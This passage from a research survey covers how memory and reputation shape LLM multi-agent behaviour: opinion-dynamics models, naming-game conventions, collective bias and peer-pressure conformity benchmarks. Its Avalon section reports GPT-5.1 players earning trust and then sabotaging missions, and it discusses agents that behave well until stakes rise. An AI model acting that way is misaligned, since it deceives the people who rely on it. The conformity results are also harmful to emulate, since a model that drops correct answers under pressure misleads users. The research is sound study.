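Past games could still provide legitimate information if a player behaves differently when evil. The agents' notes seem to support this, since the agents described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times when Bob was good and never when Bob was evil, with the same pattern for Alice and Eve. But the agents wrote these notes after learning the roles, so they may have chosen words to fit what they already knew. To show that they had recognised real differences in style, they would have to identify evil players more accurately before the roles were revealed.

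Relying on reputation does no harm in the first mission, when a good player without special knowledge has little else to go on. It is a mistake when reputation outweighs evidence from the current game. Some agents recognised this, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" because a trusted player might be evil this time.

Across games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 when agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they did not. The difference is small enough to be chance, and there is no clear sign that memory hurt the good side overall.

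### Earning trust in order to break it

An agent can also build a good reputation because it plans to exploit it. Whether this pays depends on what is at stake. Suppose a seller earns 1 point from each honest sale, and another sale follows with probability δ = 0.9. Its future honest sales are worth

δ/(1 − δ) = 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

If cheating ends a seller's business for good, it loses overall by cheating for an extra 5 points but gains by cheating for an extra 20. A reputation earned in small sales therefore gives buyers little protection in a large one, even if the record is accurate and everyone can see it.

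The malicious agents in ALIGN's tests defected from the start, which made them easier to detect. Every donation also had the same value, so there was never a particularly good moment to cheat. The tests therefore provide little evidence about agents that behave well until the stakes are high.

In Avalon, a player can help early missions succeed and then sabotage a later one. Ellawela found that evil players did this in 9 of 12 games when GPT-5.1 used medium or high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. In one game, an evil player named Eve let two missions succeed before sabotaging another. At low effort, evil players did so in none of six comparable games.

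The paper's main comparison is between higher effort, where the strategy appeared in 9 of 12 games (75%), and low effort, where it appeared in 27 of 76 games from a larger pool (36%). The paper describes this pool as the other five-player games, but those number only 70, so it apparently includes the six low-effort games as well. Most of the pool comes from the 50-game tournament, where agents carried lessons from one game to the next, so the games are not independent. The strategy also did not become steadily more common with more reasoning, appearing in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort.

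The difference may well be real, but its size is very uncertain. It is also evidence of the agents' ability to deceive more than their inclination to, because the prompts told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy.

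## How memory of past exchanges shapes opinions and conventions

A record of past exchanges can also change agents' opinions, even if it contains no cheating. Suppose an agent says that a city should build a tram line, discusses this with four others for ten rounds, and still supports the tram line at the end. There are three possible reasons. The agent may be anchoring, which means its earlier opinion influences its present one. The other agents may have influenced it by arguing for the tram line too. Or the model may have a built-in preference for trams, which it would express even without a record.

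Researchers can change the prompt to separate a model's initial leaning from the effects of its own earlier statements and other agents' messages. Asking for the model's opinion with an empty record shows its initial leaning. Deleting the agent's own earlier statements removes anchoring, and replacing the other agents' messages shows how much they affect its opinion. Few experiments do all three, so many results have more than one possible explanation.

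### Two rules for updating an opinion

The classic models of opinion dynamics represent an opinion as a number. In the rule that Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including its own:

x_i(t + 1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t).

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added the agent's initial opinion, which keeps its pull however long the discussion lasts:

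x_i(t + 1) = s_i [w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)] + (1 − s_i) x_i(1).

The agent's susceptibility to influence is s_i, which lies between 0 and 1, and its anchoring weight is 1 − s_i. When s_i = 1, the formula reduces to DeGroot's.

Suppose agent A starts at 0, agent B starts at 1, and each gives equal weight to its own opinion and the other's. Under DeGroot's rule, both move to 0.5 in the next round and stay there. With an anchoring weight of 0.4, A moves to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 and B to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The average of 0.3 and 0.7 is still 0.5, so they stay at those values in every later round.

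Anchoring differs from changing one's mind slowly. If A and B follow DeGroot's rule but each give their own current opinion a weight of 0.9, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each round, falls to about 11% of its original size after ten rounds, and eventually vanishes. A language-model agent that sees only its latest opinion can change its mind this slowly, but it cannot anchor on its first opinion, because that opinion is no longer in the prompt.

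Neither rule has a term for a model's built-in leaning, but one is easy to add. Suppose A and B start at 0 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to the average opinion, 0.2 to its own initial opinion and 0.2 to a leaning towards 1. They settle at 0.65 and 0.85. If they instead give no weight to their initial opinions and 0.8 to the average, both end up at 1, wherever they started. Two agents that ignored each other and moved towards the leaning would also end up at 1, so agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that they persuaded each other.

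### Agents that see their own past opinions

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when agents can see their own past opinions. In each run, 18 agents held opinions on whether an item should get full, partial or no funding, with a second item competing for the money. In each of 90 rounds, two random agents read each other's opinions and revised their own, so each agent made ten revisions on average. The models were Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, both now outdated.

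In the basic version, an agent saw its current opinion and its partner's. In the memory version, it also saw the opinions it had held after its previous two interactions. The table shows the percentage of agents that supported full or no funding at the end, averaged over 20 runs, when 16 of the 18 initially supported full funding. The remaining agents supported partial funding.

| Model and item | Full, no memory | Full, memory | None, no memory | None, memory |
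|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, "Thing A" | 6.7 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, affordable housing | 14.4 | 40.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3, destructive bombs | 2.2 | 12.5 | 82.8 | 67.8 |
| Mistral, "Thing A" | 0.8 | 3.6 | 95.6 | 75.0 |
| Mistral, affordable housing | 28.9 | 28.3 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Mistral, destructive bombs | 4.2 | 5.6 | 85.0 | 65.8 |

Without memory, almost all Llama agents wanted full funding for the neutral item at first, but they usually compromised on partial funding. With memory, about four times as many still supported full funding at the end. Some agents referred to their earlier opinions when justifying a new amount. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that agents with memory try to stay consistent with their past opinions.

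The evidence for Mistral is less clear. Memory did little to preserve support for full funding and mainly reduced the number of agents that ended up giving nothing. That category includes answers that avoid stating an amount. Agents that saw that they had named amounts earlier may have kept doing so, which would be consistency of format more than of opinion.

Memory reduced the effect of a built-in leaning against funding bombs. Agents often cited ethical concerns when they refused, but fewer refused when they could see their own past opinions. Results varied widely between runs, but refusals also became rarer in both models when the agents started from an even three-way split or a split between full and no funding. A record of having supported something harmful may therefore make it harder for a model's safety training to change an agent's opinion.

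Memory also preserved disagreement when agents had to pick one of the three options instead of writing freely. Cisneros-Velarde tried 63 combinations of topic and starting opinions in which the agents disagreed at first. Without memory, all 20 runs of a combination ended in agreement on partial funding for 83% of the combinations with Llama and 97% with Mistral. With memory, these shares fell to 67% and 73%.

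Each agent's memory window moved forward as it revised its opinion, so its initial opinion disappeared from its prompt after about three of its ten revisions. The agents therefore had no permanent anchor in Friedkin and Johnsen's sense. Memory may only have slowed their changes of opinion, in which case the difference would fade in longer runs.

### Fitting the two rules to discussions

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model, with stances from strongly positive to strongly negative, discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" in short posts for 20 rounds. A sentiment classifier turned each post into a number. In the version based on DeGroot's rule, agents saw their own last post and the others' posts. In the version based on Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, they also saw their own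 first post, so their initial opinion stayed in the prompt. The researchers then estimated the weights that best reproduced the opinions in each version.

| Model | Error, DeGroot | Error, Friedkin–Johnsen | Average anchoring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
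| DeepSeek V3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The anchoring weights are small. If all agents in a group had the same anchoring weight and listened to everyone equally, their final opinions would be between 2% and 18% as far apart as their initial ones.

DeGroot's rule has the smaller error for every model because each rule was matched to different discussions. It is a special case of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, so it could never fit the same data more closely. As He and colleagues point out, agents that could see their first post had different information from those that could not. Fitting both rules to both sets of discussions would separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the rule.

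The prompt also told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. This is close to an instruction to average and may explain some of the high susceptibility. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule has 25 free parameters for five agents, and the researchers had only 19 changes per agent to estimate them from. Once the agents agree, further rounds provide almost no information about which agents influence which.

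The anchoring estimates from a mixed group, with one agent from each model, give another reason for caution. Four of the five agents had an anchoring weight of almost zero. Mistral Large had the highest weight, 0.14, although it had anchored least when grouped with copies of itself. Either anchoring depends heavily on which other models are in the group, or the estimates are unreliable. He and colleagues describe the Llama agent as holding on to its strongly negative starting position, but its estimated anchoring weight was zero. It gave a weight of 0.69 to its own current opinion, which would slow any change but would not keep pulling it back to its starting position.

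### Telling influence from a built-in leaning

The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen fits cannot detect a model's own view of Noah. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) measured such leanings directly in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. Two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a statement, such as the claim that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. Each copy started with an assigned opinion from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). After every round, the researchers asked both agents for their opinions, then removed the question from the agents' record so that it could not affect the discussion. They used 12 statements and six models, and ran 25 discussions for each combination of starting opinions.

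The agents were also asked about the opposite of each statement. If an agent agrees both that Bach is greater and that he is not, its answers show a tendency to agree rather than an opinion about Bach.

The researchers treated each change in opinion as the sum of several pulls, all of which could weaken as the discussion went on. Two of them matter most here:

α(x_j − x_i) + β(b − x_i).

The α term moves agent i towards its partner's opinion, and the β term moves it towards b, the position the model favours on that topic. Different starting points help distinguish the two effects. If both agents start below b, influence alone can only bring them together between their starting points, while the model's leaning moves both upwards.

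In all six models, the leaning explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor, and the partner's influence usually came second. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, the estimated effect of the partner tended to be larger than that of the leaning, partly because these two models changed their opinions least overall. The habit of agreeing was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, reversed in Qwen2.5 7B and almost absent in GPT-4o mini and Grok.

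Brockers and colleagues also confirmed that training can change which way the agents lean. They trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, ranging from strongly dismissive to strongly concerned, and the positions the agents drifted towards changed in line with the messages. Prompting agents to hold an opinion was less reliable, since some failed to adopt an extreme one even before the discussion began.

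The study uses "anchoring" to mean the pull of the first speaker's opening opinion on the second speaker. This effect was slightly negative in five of the six models and predicted very little. The study includes no term for the agent's own earlier statements, which may help explain why most opinions moved in the first round or two and then hardly changed. The agents may have become more consistent with what they had already said, or their partner's arguments may have lost their force. Hiding an agent's earlier messages from it would help distinguish between these explanations.

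### Stable opinions without memory

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 communities, typically of 32 agents, that answered yes-or-no questions about mathematics or politics over eight rounds. In each round, an agent saw its persona, the question and the latest messages from its neighbours, sorted into friendly and unfriendly ones. It did not see the history of its interactions, so it could not anchor on its past opinions as agents with access to that history can.

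Still, agents that never changed sides were the most common type in most settings. An agent can therefore look stubborn without remembering anything, because its persona stays the same and its neighbours may keep sending similar messages.

El and colleagues describe the agents with a formula from the physics of magnets. If s_j is +1 when agent j says yes and −1 when it says no, the probability that agent i says yes next is

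σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

J_ij is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if the two agents do not communicate. β is the strength of social pressure, and g_i is the agent's predisposition on the question. With β = 1 and g_i = 0, an agent with three friendly neighbours that say yes and one that says no will say yes with probability 88%. A predisposition of −2 cancels this pressure and lowers the probability to 50%.

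The researchers improved the formula by letting friendly and unfriendly ties differ in strength. It then predicted the next opinion with 75 to 86% accuracy. This measure weights changes and non-changes equally, and guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80 to 82% in communities of 64 agents that mixed two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Without the messages, predictions were close to guessing for three of the four main models. This does not necessarily conflict with the strong leanings that Brockers and colleagues found. El and colleagues tested their formula on new questions, so each agent's predisposition had to be estimated from a numerical summary of the question and persona. Those estimates could be poor even if the predispositions were strong.

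Communities tended to move towards the correct answer in mathematics. On political questions, they drifted rightward in three of the four models. The messages agents read must have contributed to this drift, because any fixed leaning was already present in their first answers, which they gave before reading any messages. Perhaps the models wrote more convincing arguments for one side.

In most settings, the second most common type of agent changed sides more than twice. This may be partly because agents had no memory of their own last opinion. If two friendly neighbours hold opposite opinions and each adopts the other's, they swap sides every round, much like two tit-for-tat players after a mistake. An agent that could see its last opinion might stop switching. Some changes could also be noise, since each recorded opinion was the average of only five answers. Running the same communities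 with each agent's previous opinion in the prompt would measure how much anchoring to that opinion affects switching.

These results concern AI agents, not people. Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, compared agents with real Twitter users, using copies of the users' network and traits. Mistral 7B agents with memory predicted the users' later opinions with less than half the error of the best classical model. Memory contributed to this accuracy, but the users' traits contributed most. Part of the advantage may come from the agents' extra information, since classical models such as DeGroot's use only numbers.

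### The naming game

A convention is one of several equally good options that a population has settled on, such as driving on the right. Everyone benefits from choosing the same option. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions arise. Two agents meet, and each picks a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. In the versions described here, both gain points if the names match and lose points if they do not. Neither agent can profit by cheating, so there is no social dilemma, but agents still have to settle on one name when many would work equally well.

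Memory is essential. If ten names are equally likely and agents remember nothing, two agents match 10% of the time forever. With a memory of H interactions, an agent's record is a list of pairs,

{a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, …, a_h, b_h}, with h ≤ H,

where a is the name the agent proposed and b the name it received. When the list is full, each new pair pushes out the oldest. Suppose H = 2 and an agent's record is {M, Q, Q, Q}. It proposed M and heard Q, then proposed Q and heard Q. If it now proposes Q and hears M, its record becomes {Q, Q, Q, M}, and the failed attempt with M is gone.

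In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game with ten letters as the possible names. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. At each step, two randomly chosen agents interacted, and they were not told that they belonged to a group. Groups running each of the four models tested still reached a single convention. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

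### A biased convention from unbiased agents

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if all are equally good. Sometimes this happens because the model prefers certain letters. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A even without any record of past exchanges, and A became the convention. But with a list of ten letters that left out A, groups of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured certain letters, even though the agents' first choices showed no detectable preference.

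Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents react to their records of past interactions. With only two names to choose from, M and Q, agents had no clear preference in their first two interactions. After a match they almost always repeated the name, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. The bias appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had proposed M and heard Q, then proposed Q and heard M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite record, which had proposed Q and heard M, then proposed M and heard Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. Without bias, the two rates would have been equal.

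The two records are equally favourable to M and Q, so the agents broke ties in favour of M. A test with an empty record cannot reveal this preference.

Even a weak preference of this kind can decide the outcome. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction, repeat a name that matched, and choose M with probability r after a mismatch. If p is the share of agents that currently say M, two agents both say M with probability p² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected share in the next interaction is

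p² + 2p(1 − p)r.

At r = 0.5 this equals p, so only chance can favour one name. At r = 0.55 it equals p + 0.1p(1 − p), which is larger than p until everyone says M. Every agent would pass a test for bias at the start, but the share saying M would still rise from exactly 50% to 73% after ten interactions per agent and 90% after 22.

### Larger groups are more predictable

In a small group, luck can still outweigh such a drift. When 24 agents choose at random, the initial share of M typically differs from 50% by about ten percentage points, while the drift in the example adds only 2.5 points in the first interaction. With 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a point, so the drift almost always outweighs it.

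Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with real models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used a memory of five interactions and only two names, which allows 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible records. For each record, they read the probability of each name directly from the model, and they used these probabilities to simulate populations far larger than they could have run with the model itself.

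The names were pairs of words such as "her" and "his". Groups of 24 agents developed a preference where single agents had none, or amplified or reversed one that single agents already had. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

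As groups grew, the favoured word won more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of runs settled on "African" in the smallest groups and 100% in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the individual agents with the share x_k of agents that have record k:

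dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term accounts for agents leaving record k, which they do whenever they interact. The sum adds the agents that arrive at record k, where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i ends up with record k after meeting an agent with record j. If everyone remembers only the same word, nothing changes. But this state can be unstable, in which case a few agents using the other word are enough for that word to start taking over. In many cases, the state in which everyone used the less favoured word was unstable. In others, both single-word states were stable, but most starting points led to the favoured word.

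These findings are stronger evidence of collective bias than the earlier letter experiments because the researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of inferring neutrality from a limited sample of choices. The findings apply to groups of agents that all run the same model and answer before giving reasons. Mixing models with opposite preferences could weaken the bias. The models tested are also no longer current.

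### Memory length and the shape of the network

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks, where each had exactly three neighbours. Agents chose from ten letters and could remember 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Four of the eight networks, which the researchers call decentralised, had short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and more clustering, so some agents served as bridges between groups. The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations of network and memory length 18 times.

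Each round was one meeting between two neighbours, and each run lasted 1,600 rounds. The table shows how often choices matched in the last 50 rounds and how long the number of letters in use took to settle.

| Network | Memory | Matching choices | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

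Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks and greatly sped it up in centralised ones, where agents with a memory of ten needed only about 24 interactions each. A population counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, even if several remain. Longer memory left more rival letters in both kinds of network. Centralised networks kept more of them than decentralised ones, so their agents settled quickly but still disagreed. In this study, longer memory never helped a population agree on one letter, although some memory is necessary for any agreement.

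The agents' decision rule helps explain this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent picks the name its recent partners used most often. Under reinforcement learning, it picks the name that has earned it the most points on average. If an agent has proposed M twice and heard Q both times, it would pick Q under fictitious play, but anything except M under reinforcement learning. Fictitious play fitted better at every memory length, which suggests that these agents stuck with a name mostly because they remembered others' choices, not because they anchored on their own.

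An agent at the border between two groups might have two neighbours that always say M and one that always says Q. If it meets them equally often, follows the majority of its remembered partners and breaks ties at random, it says Q 33% of the time with a memory of two interactions, 21% with five and 14% with ten. An agent with a short memory often changes sides, so the border can move until one group disappears, whereas a long memory keeps the border in place. As a result, border agents that bridged different parts of a network matched their partners less often than their peers did, especially with a memory of five or ten.

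Neighbours in a dense cluster keep repeating the same name, so agents with longer memories have more consistent evidence for it. This explains why clusters settle quickly when memories are long, though different clusters may settle on different names. A few chance meetings can still change the choice of an agent that remembers only two exchanges.

Network structure also affects opinions. In Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, agents debated whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Networks that mostly connected like-minded agents could preserve distinct opinions, while more contact between camps made agreement easier. The outcome also depended on the language model.

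To check whether their results were specific to Gemini, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of its records to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94%. This suggests that the models follow similar rules, but their populations could still end up with different conventions. In the two-name example above, changing r from 0.55 to 0.45 would alter only one choice in ten after a mismatch, but the population would settle on the other name.

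### Overturning a convention

Once every agent's memory contains only successful uses of one name, the agents have no reason to change. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly such a convention holds by adding agents that always used another name. The rest of the population fully switched to that name only when the share of added agents passed a threshold. Replacing a name that the population tended to favour took a larger minority than replacing the less favoured one. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

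The length of memory should affect this threshold. Suppose 25% of agents always use the new name and the others use whichever name most of their remembered partners used. Before any of the others has switched, about 10% of those who remember five interactions will remember mostly the new name, compared with only 2% of those who remember ten. A longer memory therefore makes it harder for a few persistent agents to impose a convention, even when it would replace a bad one.

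## How a speaker's record changes its influence

DeGroot's rule does not specify where the weights that agents give one another come from. One possible source is the speaker's record. An agent that has usually been right deserves more weight than one that has usually been wrong. This reputation for accuracy differs from a reputation for cooperating, since a generous partner may get its facts wrong.

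Speakers can also be influential without any record. Their influence can come from a position of authority, such as being the listener's supervisor, or from whether they share a group label with the listener. Supervisors may be right more often than others, but the title alone does not show it. To test the effect of reputation, an experiment must therefore change the speaker's record while keeping the title and group label the same.

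### Accuracy and agreement

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Ada has been right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo 60% of the time each. Ada says yes, while Ben and Cleo say no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the agents make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of yes are

(0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 9/2.25 = 4.

There is therefore an 80% probability that the answer is yes, although the majority says no. It would take six agents like Ben to outweigh Ada. A majority vote of the three would be right 79% of the time, and a vote weighted by accuracy would be right 90% of the time.

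Often, though, an agent never learns who was right. It can still notice how often a speaker agreed with it. If the agent is right with probability p and the speaker with probability q, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If an agent is right more than half the time, more accurate speakers agree with it more often, so it can use agreement as a rough substitute for accuracy. If it is right less than half the time, more accurate speakers agree with it less often. For example, an agent that is right on only 30% of questions will agree 34% of the time with Ada, who is right on 90%, but 54% of the time with a speaker who is right on 40%. If the agent trusts whoever agrees with it, it will prefer the less accurate speaker, who will then confirm its mistakes. Copies of one model make this problem worse because they tend to share mistakes, so they can agree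 almost always without being reliable.

### KAIROS: peers that used to agree

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz with other players. They tested five older open models (from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters) on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

The model first answers a question alone. It then sees an invented history of four earlier rounds, which shows its answers next to those of three to six peers. The peers agreed with the model in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of these rounds, a percentage that Song and colleagues call the trust level. Finally, the model sees the original question again with the peers' new answers, each of which may support or oppose its first answer. Some opposing peers choose the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible. Others choose the least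 plausible wrong answer if the model was right, or the correct answer if it was wrong.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B, without extra training, ended up with the right answer.

| First answer | Peers now give | Right at 0% past agreement | Right at 100% past agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right | The most plausible wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
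| Right | The least plausible wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | The correct answer | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Past agreement made the peers more influential in every row, and the other models showed the same pattern. Peers with a perfect record of agreement corrected the model about five percentage points more often than peers with none, but they also talked it out of right answers 14 to 22 points more often.

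Giving some weight to past agreement was reasonable, since Qwen2.5 14B answered 55 to 72% of questions correctly on its own, depending on the category. In KAIROS, however, the record did not predict the peers' new answers, because the program chose them without regard to it. The "trust level" also measures only agreement, so a peer that repeated all the model's past mistakes would score 100%. When Song and colleagues published the work at a conference, they replaced "trust" with the more accurate "rapport" and called it *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*. The algorithm in the first version also assigns one trust level to all the peers in a question, so it can show that a group's record matters, but not whether a model would pick the better of two peers.

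The effect of model size depends on the measure. Larger models kept more of their correct answers (74% for Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 67% for the 3B version). Yet peers lowered the accuracy of 14B models by 12% relative to answering alone, and of 3B models by only 6%. One reason is that a model with fewer wrong answers has less to gain from being corrected. The largest model was still the most accurate with peers present.

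Training made a bigger difference. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised the average loss of accuracy from about 8% to 16%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers left the loss at about 7% but raised accuracy with peers from 52% to 59%. It did little to reduce the influence of past agreement. When peers that had always agreed with Qwen2.5 14B pushed the most plausible wrong answer, the model kept 57.7% of its right answers after this training, compared with 54.0% before.

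### Peers that used to be right

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested the effect of a peer's record of accuracy. In their first experiment, each prompt included five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. The researchers trained two small models on such prompts, then swapped the peers' roles in the final round, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap.

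When the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy barely changed (−5 to +3 percentage points). When they gave only answers, it fell by 8 to 11 points in three of four cases and rose by 8 in the fourth. The models had hardly learned to use the record. Ignoring it is defensible if a model can check the peers' arguments, but these models did not check them very well. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50% in every case, and below 15% when the peers gave no reasons.

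Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question with the profiles, but not the history, in its prompt. This raised the accuracy of untrained Qwen2.5 3B on coding questions from 50% to 76% when peers gave only answers.

Larger models benefited most when one peer was honest and three argued for wrong answers. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 84% to 98%, and GPT-5.2's from 86% to 89%. With ordinary peers of mixed ability, the gains were small, and accuracy sometimes fell. The test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so many of the differences amount to one or two answers. The larger models in the comparison group saw no history, so the gains reflect the value of the record more than that of splitting the task.

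The method also makes a model more likely to be misled when a peer with a good record starts giving wrong answers. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%, because it now trusted the peer that had always been right.

The histories did not mark the correct answers, so the model had to judge the old answers itself. If it relies on its own knowledge to do this, it is again partly measuring how much the speaker agrees with it. The method should work best when the old questions are easier for the model than the new one, and worst on topics where the model is confidently wrong.

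### Peers with a label but no record

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave peers group labels but no history. In each trial, seven peers gave the same wrong answer to a question. The researchers measured conformity, meaning how often the model gave up its own answer for the peers' answer. Without group labels, the 12 open models conformed in 13.3% of trials.

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
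|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colour groups had the largest effect, although colour is unrelated to who is likely to be right. Only the comparison between the two columns isolates the label's effect, because the trials without groups also lacked the sentence that assigned the model to one. The increase for the model's own family and the decrease for humans were small enough to be due to chance. If models do give extra weight to their own family, they should give it less weight instead, because copies that share mistakes provide less independent evidence.

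Adding an eighth peer that gave the correct answer did not reliably reduce conformity. Conformity hardly changed when this peer belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the eighth peer came from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of groups. In the human experiments that inspired this test, a single ally sharply reduced conformity.

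Having models write out their reasoning halved conformity to 6.7% when the peers had no labels, and it removed most of the differences between groups. Labelling the peers as safety-aligned changed overall conformity, but the models still preferred their own group.

### Who can move an auditor's estimate?

Wang (2026) varied the speaker's job in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*. Eight recent models, some at several reasoning settings, played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as how much the client should set aside for unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

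After the agent gave its estimate, one of four people called it too high or too low without offering evidence: the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). A control message only asked the agent to confirm or revise its estimate. The table shows how much further the estimate moved after the criticism than after the control message, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the team's expectation. It combines the "too high" and "too low" cases.

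| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 35.7 |

The partner moved the average estimate in nine of the 12 model settings, and the colleague and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. The CFO had much less influence. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered their estimates towards management's figure at the CFO's request. Gemma's figure for the CFO was large because Gemma accepted every suggestion to be more cautious, but almost never one to be less cautious.

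Wang concludes that the agents distinguish people by whether they have a stake in the result, not by whether they belong to the firm. The evidence is suggestive. The outside reviewer moved estimates significantly more than the CFO did in ten of the 12 settings, but in only four after a correction for multiple testing. Agents revised less when someone hinted at a promotion or a job with the client, and they described such offers as a threat to their independence.

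GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates almost only when someone asked for a more cautious one, whereas Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma could become more or less cautious. The cases have no correct answer, so neither pattern proves that an agent became more or less accurate. A colleague's disagreement can be evidence if that colleague is usually right, but these challengers had no track record, so the agents had to infer their reliability from a job title.

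### Taking the speaker away

A model that adopts its peers' answer may be responding to the peers, or only to an answer repeated in its prompt. Hu and Qu (2026) separated these effects in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines supporting a wrong answer and asked again. In one version, the lines were bare statements such as "The answer is B." The table shows how often models gave up an initially correct answer.

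| Text before the second answer | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six bare statements of the wrong answer | 66.5% |
| The same statements from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Similar statements from peers with names | 66.8% |
| Statements from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

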